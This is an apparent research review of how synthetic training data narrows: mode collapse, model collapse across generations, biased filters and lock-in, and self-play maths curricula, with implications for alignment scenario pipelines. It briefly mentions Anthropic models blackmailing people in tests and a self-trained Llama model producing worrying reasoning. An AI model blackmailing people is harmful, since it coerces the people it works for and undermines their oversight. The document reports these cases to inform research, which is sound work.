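Using several generators may not fill many of the gaps, because different models may return to the same situations. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

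To compare the answers, they used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related meanings. A similarity score near 1 means a close match. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

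For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers from a pool of 25 models. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would come from one model if the models had nothing in common. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

The study also points to a possible cause. It collected 25 ratings from people for each of 750 answers, plus 12,500 judgements comparing answers in pairs. Automatic scorers, including preference models, agreed with people less well on answers that people rated about equally. Such a scorer can give one of two equally good answers a higher score, and reinforcement learning will amplify the difference.

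Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenge three of these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, starting with the two clusters. They gathered 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and a weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the original study's models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%. The pattern was one dominant idea followed by many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

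If the concern is gaps, one dominant idea is about as bad as two. But the rare ideas show that the models can produce alternatives without a special prompt. This is more consistent with a situation having a small q than with it being outside the support, where q is zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That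 is about two to three times the stricter baseline, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

No one yet knows how varied people's answers would be. "Time is a river" is an old human metaphor, and many people might repeat it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowdworkers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

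The third dispute is about remedies. *Artificial Hivemind* tried one sampling method, which made little difference, and concluded, in the wording quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, that the problem needed solutions in training. They replied by testing five rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and all five raised the measured diversity. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is milder and presents training and sampling as parts of a broader approach. It also says that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

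The rewordings had less effect on the number of ideas. Under the strongest one, many more answers became impossible for a model to classify. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. This is the more worrying result for a developer of alignment data, because a prompt that asks for originality may produce new descriptions of the same few situations.

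### Too narrow or too varied

A model can also be too varied. To say which, one needs a target, such as the answers of a human population. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with its target by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

C(π) = Σ π(a)², R = C(model) / C(target)

The sum runs over all possible answers a. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two people picked at random agree half the time. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so R is 1.64. The model is too narrow when R is above 1 and too varied when R is below 1.

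On three large opinion surveys, three of four small open models had typical values of R between 1.6 and 2.9. Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned all four on people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's R came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move R further from the human level, as it did for one model whose R started close to that level and rose to 2.22 before recovering.

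For programming problems, variety was measured by comparing the structure of programs, and R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before the new fine-tuning. Two Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers even though both had already been through ordinary instruction training, so that training does not always leave a model too narrow. The comparison may overstate the models' variety, though. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as code, so some of the extra variety may have been mistakes. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved R closer to 1 for all four models, raising it where it had been below 1 and lowering it where it had been above.

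Skobelev and colleagues also prove that C differs between the model and its target by at most the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution predicts another. So a model that imitates its target closely enough has about the right amount of variety.

A model can match a population's variety and still give different answers. A model that answers yes 70% of the time has the same C as a population that answers yes 30% of the time. Rare answers also barely affect C. A type of situation with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 contributes one trillionth to C, so it could disappear without visibly changing R.

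### From stories to alignment scenarios

None of these experiments measured scenarios written for alignment training. Hamilton and Mimno studied stories, as did Mozo Quesada and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues added poems, jokes, lists, maths problems and dialogues in which one person asks another for a donation. Jiang and colleagues used open-ended requests, Schaeffer and colleagues used mostly metaphors, and Skobelev and colleagues used opinions and code.

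The explanation for the narrowing applies beyond lighthouses, to any request with many acceptable answers and a scorer that slightly favours some of them. "Invent a situation that puts this principle to the test" is such a request, so some repetition is likely there too. Kutasov and colleagues found repetitive phrasing in their early batches.

The degree of repetition could be quite different under the procedure of Kutasov and colleagues than with a prompt as vague as "Write a story". Their procedure gives the generator a principle and a type of prompt before asking for a scenario, and each new principle pushes the model towards a different part of its distribution. However, Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex story prompts, though they give no figures.

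The closest measurement suggests less narrowing than the stories do. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compared moral dilemmas written by a model with dilemmas from the literature. The two sets were about equally varied, measured by how many independent directions of meaning each covered. The literature scored slightly higher under all three methods of comparing texts, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. In about 15% of the generated dilemmas, a person could have satisfied both duties at once, so these were not true dilemmas.

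That is good evidence against a collapse as severe as the one in the stories. It is much weaker evidence about rare situations, because a set can lose one unusual type and keep nearly the same score. The dilemmas from the literature are also a selection, and they may be missing the same situations as the model's dilemmas. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on synthetic conversations with experts, argues that the most useful training examples are rare and safety-relevant situations, such as a user gradually disclosing something serious, and that ordinary sampling produces these least often. The passage cites earlier work for this claim and includes no measurement of its own, but the sharpening formula predicts the same pattern.

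The harm from repetition also depends on what repeats. A thousand scenarios about a man called Elias could present a thousand different temptations, and the shared name would probably do little harm. But if the names, trades and cities vary while every scenario is about faked expenses, the model gets practice with only one temptation, even though the set would look far more varied if measured by counting names.

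## What is lost when each model learns from the one before

Mode collapse narrows the output of a single model. Model collapse is a separate kind of loss that can build up when each model in a chain trains on text the previous one wrote. Rare content disappears first, and if the chain is long enough, the quality of everything else declines too. Alignment training at least roughly resembles such a chain, since Claude writes material for training future versions of Claude. How much is lost depends on what else each model learns from and on the method for choosing which outputs to keep.

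### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The effect appears even without language. Suppose we draw n numbers from a bell curve and fit a new curve whose mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) match those of the numbers. We then draw n numbers from the new curve, fit a third, and so on. Each curve stands for a model, and each round is one generation.

The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance tends to come out low. On average, each generation keeps a fraction 1 − 1/n of the variance, which gives

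expected variance after m generations = (1 − 1/n)^m × original variance

With n = 100, each generation loses 1%. After 100 generations, 0.99^100 of the variance remains, or about 37%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant across generations. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the curve still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks towards zero in nearly every chain, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average from falling. The number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to n, so collapse could take very long with large datasets.

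### Why rare types disappear first

Suppose the data consist of scenarios, and each model learns how often each type occurs and writes new scenarios with the same frequencies. As with a single model, a type with probability q is missing from n samples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. In a chain, a type that falls from 20 examples to 12 can return to 20 in a later generation. But a type that goes missing is lost permanently, because the next model learns a frequency of zero for it, so neither that model nor any later one writes an example.

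Suresh and colleagues also work out how long a type lasts. If it has c examples in the original data, the chance that it has vanished after k generations of copying is about exp(−c × g), where g is 1 for the first generation and lies between 1/k and 3/k after that. For a rare type in a large dataset, this gives:

| Examples at the start | Lost after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
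| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically zero | practically zero | 14% |

A type with ten times as many examples lasts about ten times as many generations.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the factor 1 − 1/n applies here too. On average, each generation keeps that fraction of the previous generation's diversity, measured as the chance that two random scenarios are of different types. Eventually only one type is left. The chance that a given type is the one left equals its original share of the data, so a type that began at 1% ends up as the only type in 1% of chains.

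Unlike a table of frequencies, a real language model can combine things it learned separately, so it may still produce a type that is absent from the data. But it also adds mistakes that the table doesn't.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

Most of the debate about model collapse goes back to a 2024 *Nature* article by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose the rare parts of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and is usually much less varied. Early collapse is the stage that matters for coverage gaps, and it is easy to miss because rare examples contribute little to average scores.

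In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125m on the artificial data and repeated the process. Each model trained on artificial data predicted real articles less well than a model trained on the originals, though it still learned part of the task. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a passage on architecture, and the model nine generations later wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

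Keeping a random 10% of the original data in every generation reduced the damage to a minor loss, though these runs also trained for twice as long, which may account for some of the improvement. The models generated text with beam search, which may have made the damage worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so each generation discarded unlikely text in addition to what was lost by chance.

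In the experiment without original data, each generation's output replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that training data usually accumulate. They compared replacement with training each model on the original data plus everything earlier models generated.

They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories, starting each generation from scratch. When new stories replaced old ones, the models' predictions of held-out stories got steadily worse. When the stories accumulated, the predictions stayed as good or improved. The accumulating models also had more data, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with an equally large set of purely generated ones. Quality still fell, only more slowly. (The "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so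 this experiment began with synthetic text too.)

For a simple case, fitting a linear formula to noisy data, the difference has an exact form. Let E be the error of the first model. After m generations the error is

- E × m, if each new dataset replaces the last
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m²), if the data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise is scaled by 1/i² in the squared error. If ever larger generated datasets replace the earlier data instead, the terms are 1/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

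| Design | What generation i trains on | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | The latest output only | 100 E |
| Replace with more each time | i times as much, all from the latest model | about 5.2 E |
| Accumulate | The original data and all output since | about 1.6 E |

### Whether mixing prevents collapse or delays it

The bound settles the question of average error in linear models, but it is less reassuring about rare content. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The paper counts only notably worsening error as collapse, so this is a mild case by its standard, but the loss of such details would matter to a developer worried about missing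 situations.

Whether models collapse also depends on the proportion of generated to real data. Seddik and colleagues studied models that train on a fixed body of real data plus the output of the latest model only. They found that real data can prevent collapse if the amount of generated data stays below a limit, and recommend using considerably less generated than original data. In the accumulating design, the original data shrink to a hundredth of the total by the hundredth generation, yet the error in the linear case remains bounded.

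Real data aren't strictly necessary for later generations if the generated datasets grow fast enough. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) give the example of estimating an average. With n samples per generation, each generation adds 1/n to the expected squared error. If the number of samples doubles every generation, the error never exceeds twice that of a model trained on the real data, but by the tenth doubling there must be 1,024 times as many samples. More generally, the number of samples has to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations, and faster still when the estimation method is biased.

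Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe both sides of the dispute in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*. Some researchers have found that even a small share of synthetic data lowers performance, while others calculate that variance takes so many generations to vanish that the loss rarely matters in practice. Shi and colleagues argue that variance is the wrong measure. They trained a chain of image generators, starting from 32,768 small photographs. The early models produced new images, but after several generations the models could only copy images from their training data. The images covered nearly as wide a range as before but formed many tight clusters. An alignment dataset could cluster in the same way, with scenarios from medicine, law and finance that all involve the same few temptations.

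### When a filter chooses what to keep

All of these calculations assume that the new data are a fair sample of what the model produces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the effect of human filtering for later work, but developers filter nearly all alignment data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that a biased filter can destroy variety in a chain of models even when all the old data stay in the pool.

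The model is again a bell curve. Each generation produces candidates, a filter keeps those closest to some preferred target, and the survivors join the accumulated data. Without the filter, accumulation is safe because the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n) / (π/√n) of its original value, which is about 98% for n = 100. With the filter, the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero.

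Keeping the old data in the pool does not prevent the loss of variance, as an example shows. Suppose the new samples follow a bell curve and the filter keeps the half nearest the centre, which has only 14% of the full variance. Adding the first filtered batch lowers the pool's variance to 57% of the original. The next model learns from this narrower pool, so its samples are already less varied before the filter removes the outer half. About 14% of the original variance is left after 10 generations, and about 2% after 100. The decline never stops, though it slows because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

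The experiments are less clear-cut than the proof. Qiao and colleagues had image generators produce four candidates for every image kept, and filters compared the candidates with small, lopsided sets of real photographs. The candidate pool did not include the original training images. After ten generations on one dataset, a filter that kept images near the centre of its reference set scored 0.35 on a measure of diversity, against 0.48 for random selection. On two other datasets, the same filter scored higher than random selection. Comparing candidates with references built from ten different holders of data gave more diversity than random selection on all three datasets. Shi and colleagues also slowed the decline by choosing images that were unlike one another. A filter's effect therefore depends on what it selects for, and selecting for variety can help.

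For alignment data, the filter is usually a judge model or a list of faults to avoid. If the filter keeps familiar, plausible dilemmas slightly more often than others, and the next generator learns from what it kept, this result gives a reason to expect the range of scenarios to narrow steadily, even if the developer never deletes an old one. A judge without this bias would not have this effect.

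### Lock-in and anchoring

Qiao and colleagues give the filter a fixed target. A chain can also develop its own target by favouring whatever it happened to accept early on. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse this in *NOVA*, a mathematical study of whether AI systems can keep discovering new knowledge by training on their own verified results. The equations apply to any loop that generates candidates, checks them, stores the accepted ones and retrains, including a scenario pipeline built that way.

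Let Q_t(x) be the probability that the generator writes x in round t, and let the score s(x) be 1 if x is among the accepted outputs and 0 otherwise. The next generator is the distribution Q that makes the following as large as possible:

η × (average score under Q) − KL(Q ‖ Q_t) − λ × KL(Q ‖ B)

The number η sets how strongly retraining favours accepted outputs. The first KL divergence keeps the new generator close to the current one. B is a fixed base distribution, such as the pretrained model's, and λ sets how strongly B holds the generator in place. Avestimehr and colleagues call this anchoring.

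Without an anchor, λ is zero and the solution is

Q_{t+1}(x) ∝ Q_t(x) × exp(η s(x))

Suppose two dilemmas are equally likely at the start. The loop has accepted the first, about faked expenses, but the second, about the charity's bookkeeping agent, has not come up yet. Each round multiplies the ratio of the first dilemma's probability to the second's by e^η, so the logarithm of that ratio (the log-odds) grows by η. With η = 0.5, ten rounds add 5 to the log-odds, making the expenses dilemma e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other.

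With an anchor, each round divides the existing log-odds by 1 + λ and then adds η / (1 + λ). If λ = 1, each round halves the log-odds and adds 0.25. They go from 0 to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, and level off at 0.5, which is η / λ. The ratio levels off at e^0.5, or about 1.65.

| Rounds | Ratio without an anchor | Ratio with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.62 |
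| 10 | 148 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 1.65 |

The anchor has to be strong in relation to the reward. With λ = 0.1, the ratio also levels off, but only at 148.

Without an anchor, the loss can be permanent even though no probability ever reaches zero. Suppose the bookkeeping dilemma starts 100,000 times less likely than the accepted one, and each round draws 10,000 scenarios. Its probability falls so fast that the expected number of appearances over all future rounds is at most about 0.25, so the chance that it never appears is at least about 75%. A generator with fixed probabilities would eventually produce it, and so would an anchored one. With η = 0.5 and λ = 1, in a chain that starts at the base distribution, no type ever falls below about 61% of its base probability.

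However, anchoring preserves the generator's support without extending it. The anchored solution multiplies a power of Q_t(x) by a power of B(x), so if either is zero, the result is zero. A situation that the base distribution never produces will therefore never appear, and one with a base probability of 1 in 1,000,000 stays about that rare. Adding real examples to the training data, by contrast, can bring back a type that the generator has lost. Avestimehr and colleagues say that new support has to come from somewhere else, such as recombining existing outputs, deliberate exploration or human guidance.

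They also find that errors in checking become more harmful as a loop runs out of new material. Suppose half of all drafts are flawed, and a judge accepts 1% of the flawed drafts and 90% of the sound ones. If only one draft in 1,000 is both sound and of a new type, the pool gains more than five flawed scenarios for every sound new one. If retraining favours the flawed ones, the next generator writes more of them.

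The model is deliberately simple. It describes how probabilities change but leaves out how a neural network learns. In a neural network, the effect of rewarding one accepted scenario could spread to similar ones the loop has never seen. The value of 0.5 for η is only an illustration, since nobody has measured η for a real alignment pipeline.

### Where alignment data fit in

Pretraining is the best reason to expect an anchor. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI account of how it updates ChatGPT, in which the company starts by fine-tuning a pretrained base model. If every generation starts from a model trained mostly on human text, each one narrows a broad distribution rather than one that is already narrow. The penalty in reinforcement learning, β, also acts as an anchor if the reference model comes from pretraining each time, but if the reference is the previous finished model,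 it corresponds to NOVA's case without an anchor.

A fresh start does not guarantee safety. Shumailov and colleagues also started every generation from the same pretrained model, and the chain still degraded. A fresh start preserves what the new model is able to write, but the scenarios it trains on come from an older model that has been through all of its alignment training. The knowledge that charities sometimes pay relatives twice can survive in every generation while no generation's alignment data contain such a case.

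People revise the constitution, so it brings in information from outside the chain of models. In the procedure of Kutasov and colleagues, the generator reads the constitution before it writes any scenarios. A new passage about AI agents that handle money, for example, can bring back a type of situation that earlier data had lost, which NOVA's anchor can't do. Developers also add data after a failure, as Anthropic did when its models blackmailed people in tests. Both methods depend on someone having noticed the problem.

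Selection has the opposite effect. The published pipelines use judges and filters at several steps, and the next model learns from whatever they favor. The chain of models is still short, since *Constitutional AI* dates from the end of 2022, and the datasets are large. Based on the frequency table, ten generations of chance alone would rarely remove a type with 100 examples. A consistent preference can narrow the data even with large samples and few generations, so it is the more likely cause of serious narrowing.

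OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a preference spreading through the company's released models. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main cause was a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

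The habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this partly to a loop in which rewarded answers became fine-tuning data, and it found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

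This is good evidence that a small preference can outlast the feature that caused it and reach the next model. It is weaker evidence about lock-in, because OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of reusing answers from the effect of a reward in one setting spreading to others. The model also mentioned goblins too often, which users noticed and a search could count. When a type of dilemma stops appearing, users have nothing to complain about and there is no word to search for.

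No developer appears to have published the information that would show which regime its alignment data are in. This would include how many scenarios each generation inherits and how many new ones it adds, which model writes them, what share comes from people, and how often each type of situation appears from one generation to the next. The experiments on chains of models used encyclopedia articles, children's stories, molecules and pictures. None followed ethical dilemmas or agents' tasks through even two generations of alignment training.

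## What happens when a model sets its own exercises

In self-play, a model sets tasks for itself, or for a copy, and learns from attempting them. Self-play first succeeded in games such as Go, where a program improves by playing against itself. With language models, one copy writes problems and another tries to solve them. Self-play on mathematics problems is the closest well-measured case of a model writing its own curriculum. Researchers have tracked these problems closely from one round of training to the next, and their range usually shrinks within a few rounds.

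### The challenger and the solver

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) start with two copies of a pretrained model. One copy, the challenger, writes maths problems, and the other, the solver, answers them. No person supplies a problem or an answer.

In the first half of each round, only the challenger learns. For every problem x that it writes, the solver gives ten answers. The most common answer stands in for the correct one, and p̂ is the share of the ten that match it. The challenger's reward is

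r(x) = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − |C|/B)

Without the last term, the reward is 1 when half the answers agree, 0.6 when seven in ten agree, and 0 when all of them do. The last term penalises repetition. B is the number of problems in the current batch, and |C| is how many of them are worded like x, counting x itself. If a quarter of the batch has nearly the same wording, the reward for each of those problems falls by 0.25.

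In the second half, the challenger stays fixed and writes 8,000 problems. The researchers keep the problems where three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and train the solver to give the majority answer. The next round begins with the improved solver.

The target success rate is one half because the solver learns by comparing its better answers with its worse ones. If all its answers to a problem get the same score, it has nothing to compare. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, and this is largest at p = ½.

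After three rounds, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 49.1% on seven maths benchmarks, up from 42.6%. But p̂ measures agreement, and the majority answer can be wrong. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the majority answer was right for 79% of the problems in the first round and 63% in the third.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model to set and solve problems about short Python programs, and checks the answers by running code. In the first type of problem, the solver gets a program and an input and has to predict the output. In the second, it gets a program and an output and has to find an input that works. In the third, it has to write a program that fits some examples. Before accepting a problem, the system runs the program to make sure that it works and gives the same result twice.

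The reward for writing a problem is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. A problem solved in one attempt out of eight gets a reward of 0.875. This problem is usable because a checker can confirm the single correct answer, whereas R-Zero would discard it because the majority answer is unreliable when so few answers agree.

The loop began with one program that returns its input. A coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths benchmarks after practising only on code. It averaged 50.4% across maths and coding, compared with 48.6% for the best similar model trained on problems chosen by people. But the checker covers only the final answer, and Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying reasoning. They call for work on safety.

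### How the range of problems shrinks

R-Zero's gains don't last. The smallest model Huang and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, did best after the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model got worse in the fourth. Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds in *R-Diverse*. The 4B model's maths average fell from 49.1% after round three to 42.9% after round five, almost back to where it started. An 8B model's average fell less, from 54.7% to 53.1%.

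Wrong majority answers probably explain only part of the decline. Huang and colleagues found that the 0.6B model began to decline when about 71% of its majority answers were right, whereas the 4B model was still improving when fewer than half were. They suggested that a form of model collapse might also be involved.

Li and colleagues measured the repetition directly by using GPT-4o to compare new problems with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share classified as equivalent to an earlier problem rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's repetition penalty fell over the same rounds, so by that measure the problems were becoming more varied.

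The penalty misses the repetition for two reasons. It compares problems only within a batch, so the challenger can reuse problems from previous rounds. It also compares only their wording. A problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares little wording with one about cars and wheels, but both may require the same pair of equations, in which case a solver that practises both learns only one skill.

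Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, compared the generated problems with about 12,500 existing competition problems, sorted by meaning into 128 clusters. Problems from the untrained model fell into 89 of the clusters, and problems from the R-Zero challenger into only 65. One cluster held 951 problems, more than a third of the total. In almost all of them, the task was to find the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

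Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that nearly all of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. Average agreement among the 4B solver's answers rose from 0.50 to 0.86, which means most problems had become too easy to be useful.

Two common measures of diversity stayed flat throughout despite the change: Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, and the share of problems whose meaning is far from that of every earlier problem. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different kinds of problem, did show the stagnation. A developer can therefore detect this kind of narrowing only with a suitable measure, and waiting several rounds to check may be too late.

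### Ways to keep the problems varied

Li and colleagues give the challenger a memory that stores a numerical summary of each usable problem from every round. The challenger earns less reward for a new problem if it is too close to any single stored problem, or too close to the stored problems on average. They penalize average closeness because a problem can differ from each earlier one and still belong to a topic that already has many problems. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget skills as the topics change.

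To compare skills instead of wording, Li and colleagues have another model translate each problem into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral names such as x and y in place of chickens and cars. They then measure how similar the programs are. With the 4B model, the full method reached 52.6% after five rounds, compared with 49.6% without the memory and 50.5% without the comparison of skills.

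Mishra's method, Prism, works like an archive with 128 shelves, one for each cluster. It counts how many recent problems have gone to each shelf and pays more for those that go to a neglected one:

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × e^(−n/n̄))

Here n is the count for the problem's cluster and n̄ is the average count. The reward is nearly six times the difficulty score for a problem in an almost empty cluster, about 2.8 times for one in an average cluster, and barely more than the score itself for one in a very crowded cluster. The difficulty score is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree and zero when fewer than 50% or more than 90% do. Because the reward is a multiple of this score, a problem that scores zero gets no reward, however rare it is.

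With this reward, the problems covered 107 of the 128 clusters. The strength of the bonus mattered a good deal. On one benchmark, Prism scored 81.0% and R-Zero 79.6%, but replacing the 5 in the formula with 1 lowered Prism's score to 78.3%, and replacing it with 8 lowered it to 78.8%. If the bonus is too large, the challenger starts to produce problems from obscure clusters at the expense of quality.

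Dineen and colleagues' method, vocabulary dropout, does not change the reward. For each batch, it randomly selects 15% or 25% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary and sets their probability to zero, sparing only those needed for the format. If "divisible" is blocked in one batch, the challenger can't rely on its usual polynomial problem. The blocked tokens change with each batch, so no fixed substitute will always work. Sampling rules that always cut off unlikely tokens narrow a model's output, but random blocking broadened it here. With 25% of tokens blocked, the 8B challenger used 52% more distinct tokens over the run than without blocking.

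Other methods bring in material from outside the loop. *R-Few*, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows the challenger a few human-written examples and keeps problems of medium difficulty from both the synthetic and the human pools. SPICE has the challenger write problems from passages in a large collection of documents, which also supply the answers. Mishra points out that R-Few's examples bias the problems towards the topics people chose, and the document collection SPICE uses has gaps of its own.

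*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, DiagEvo, that instead uses a record of the solver's mistakes. A separate model compares a failed solution with one that reached the majority answer, finds the first point where their reasoning differs, and records the apparent cause of the error. The challenger then writes new problems aimed at the most frequent causes, mixed with freely chosen ones. DiagEvo had the best averages in the paper's comparison.

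The table gives average benchmark scores for R-Zero and for each remedy.

| Remedy | 4B model: R-Zero → remedy | 8B model: R-Zero → remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and comparison of skills (Li and colleagues) | 49.1 → 52.6 | 54.7 → 56.5 |
| Archive of clusters (Mishra) | 49.9 → 52.5 | not tested |
| Blocking 15% of tokens (Dineen and colleagues) | 38.3 → 39.3 | 39.4 → 41.1 |
| Blocking 25% of tokens (Dineen and colleagues) | 38.3 → 36.5 | 39.4 → 43.8 |
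| Documents (SPICE, in Wei and colleagues) | 47.9 → 50.2 | 53.8 → 53.9 |
| Human examples (R-Few, in Wei and colleagues) | 47.9 → 49.9 | 53.8 → 55.1 |
| Record of mistakes (Wei and colleagues) | 47.9 → 53.5 | 53.8 → 57.4 |

The studies used different benchmarks and settings, so the remedies can't be ranked by their gains. Some of the comparisons are also less reliable than they look. Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as coming from a rerun, but they are identical to the ones Huang and colleagues published. Wei and colleagues took the SPICE and R-Few scores from an earlier paper. Dineen and colleagues reported a standard error of 7.7 points for R-Zero's score on one of the six benchmarks with the 8B model.

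Still, there is good evidence that variety itself helps. Dineen and colleagues took the final problem sets from their 8B runs, kept only the problems whose answers GPT-5-mini had independently confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on the R-Zero problems scored 38.2%, and the one trained on the problems from vocabulary dropout scored 41.3%. Since both sets had confirmed answers, wrong labels are unlikely to explain the difference.

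### What a checker makes possible

A checker accepts any correct solution, however unusual, so a system can try an enormous number of strange ideas and keep the few that work. In 2026, AI systems solved several long-open mathematical problems, some with proofs that a computer could check. These results show that a search with a reliable checker can go far beyond a model's typical output, though they don't show that self-play was responsible.

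In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find the same pattern. Training a model on its own output works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and works less well where they can't. Improvements tend to be larger where the checks are stronger.

Dineen and colleagues explain the difference by comparing language with games. In Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so an opponent can stay difficult only by playing well. A challenger that writes in ordinary language can get divided answers with either a hard problem or a badly worded one, and R-Zero rewards both equally.

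A checker may also make it safer for one model to both set and solve the problems. When Huang and colleagues used a single model as challenger and solver, its majority answers were right for 63% of first-round problems, compared with 71% for two separate models, and its score began to fall after that round. *Absolute Zero* also uses a single model, but it determines the correct answers by running code. The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. It is relevant to alignment data because Claude writes, reviews and answers the scenarios in Kutasov and colleagues' procedure.

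### Replacing the checker with a judge

No program can check whether an AI agent was right to report its employer. The nearest substitute is a judge model, and *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-play can work with one. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task, such as writing a plan or a long explanation. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same material and lists criteria for a good answer. The solver doesn't receive the article and has to search for what it needs. The frozen copy then marks each criterion as met or not, and the challenger's reward is highest when the solver's average score is one half.

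After three rounds, one 7B model's average on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8. Training it instead on about 9,000 prompts prepared by people raised the average to 33.4. Two other models gained less, and one of them scored slightly lower than it did when trained on the prepared prompts. So it is possible to measure a pass rate without an exact checker.

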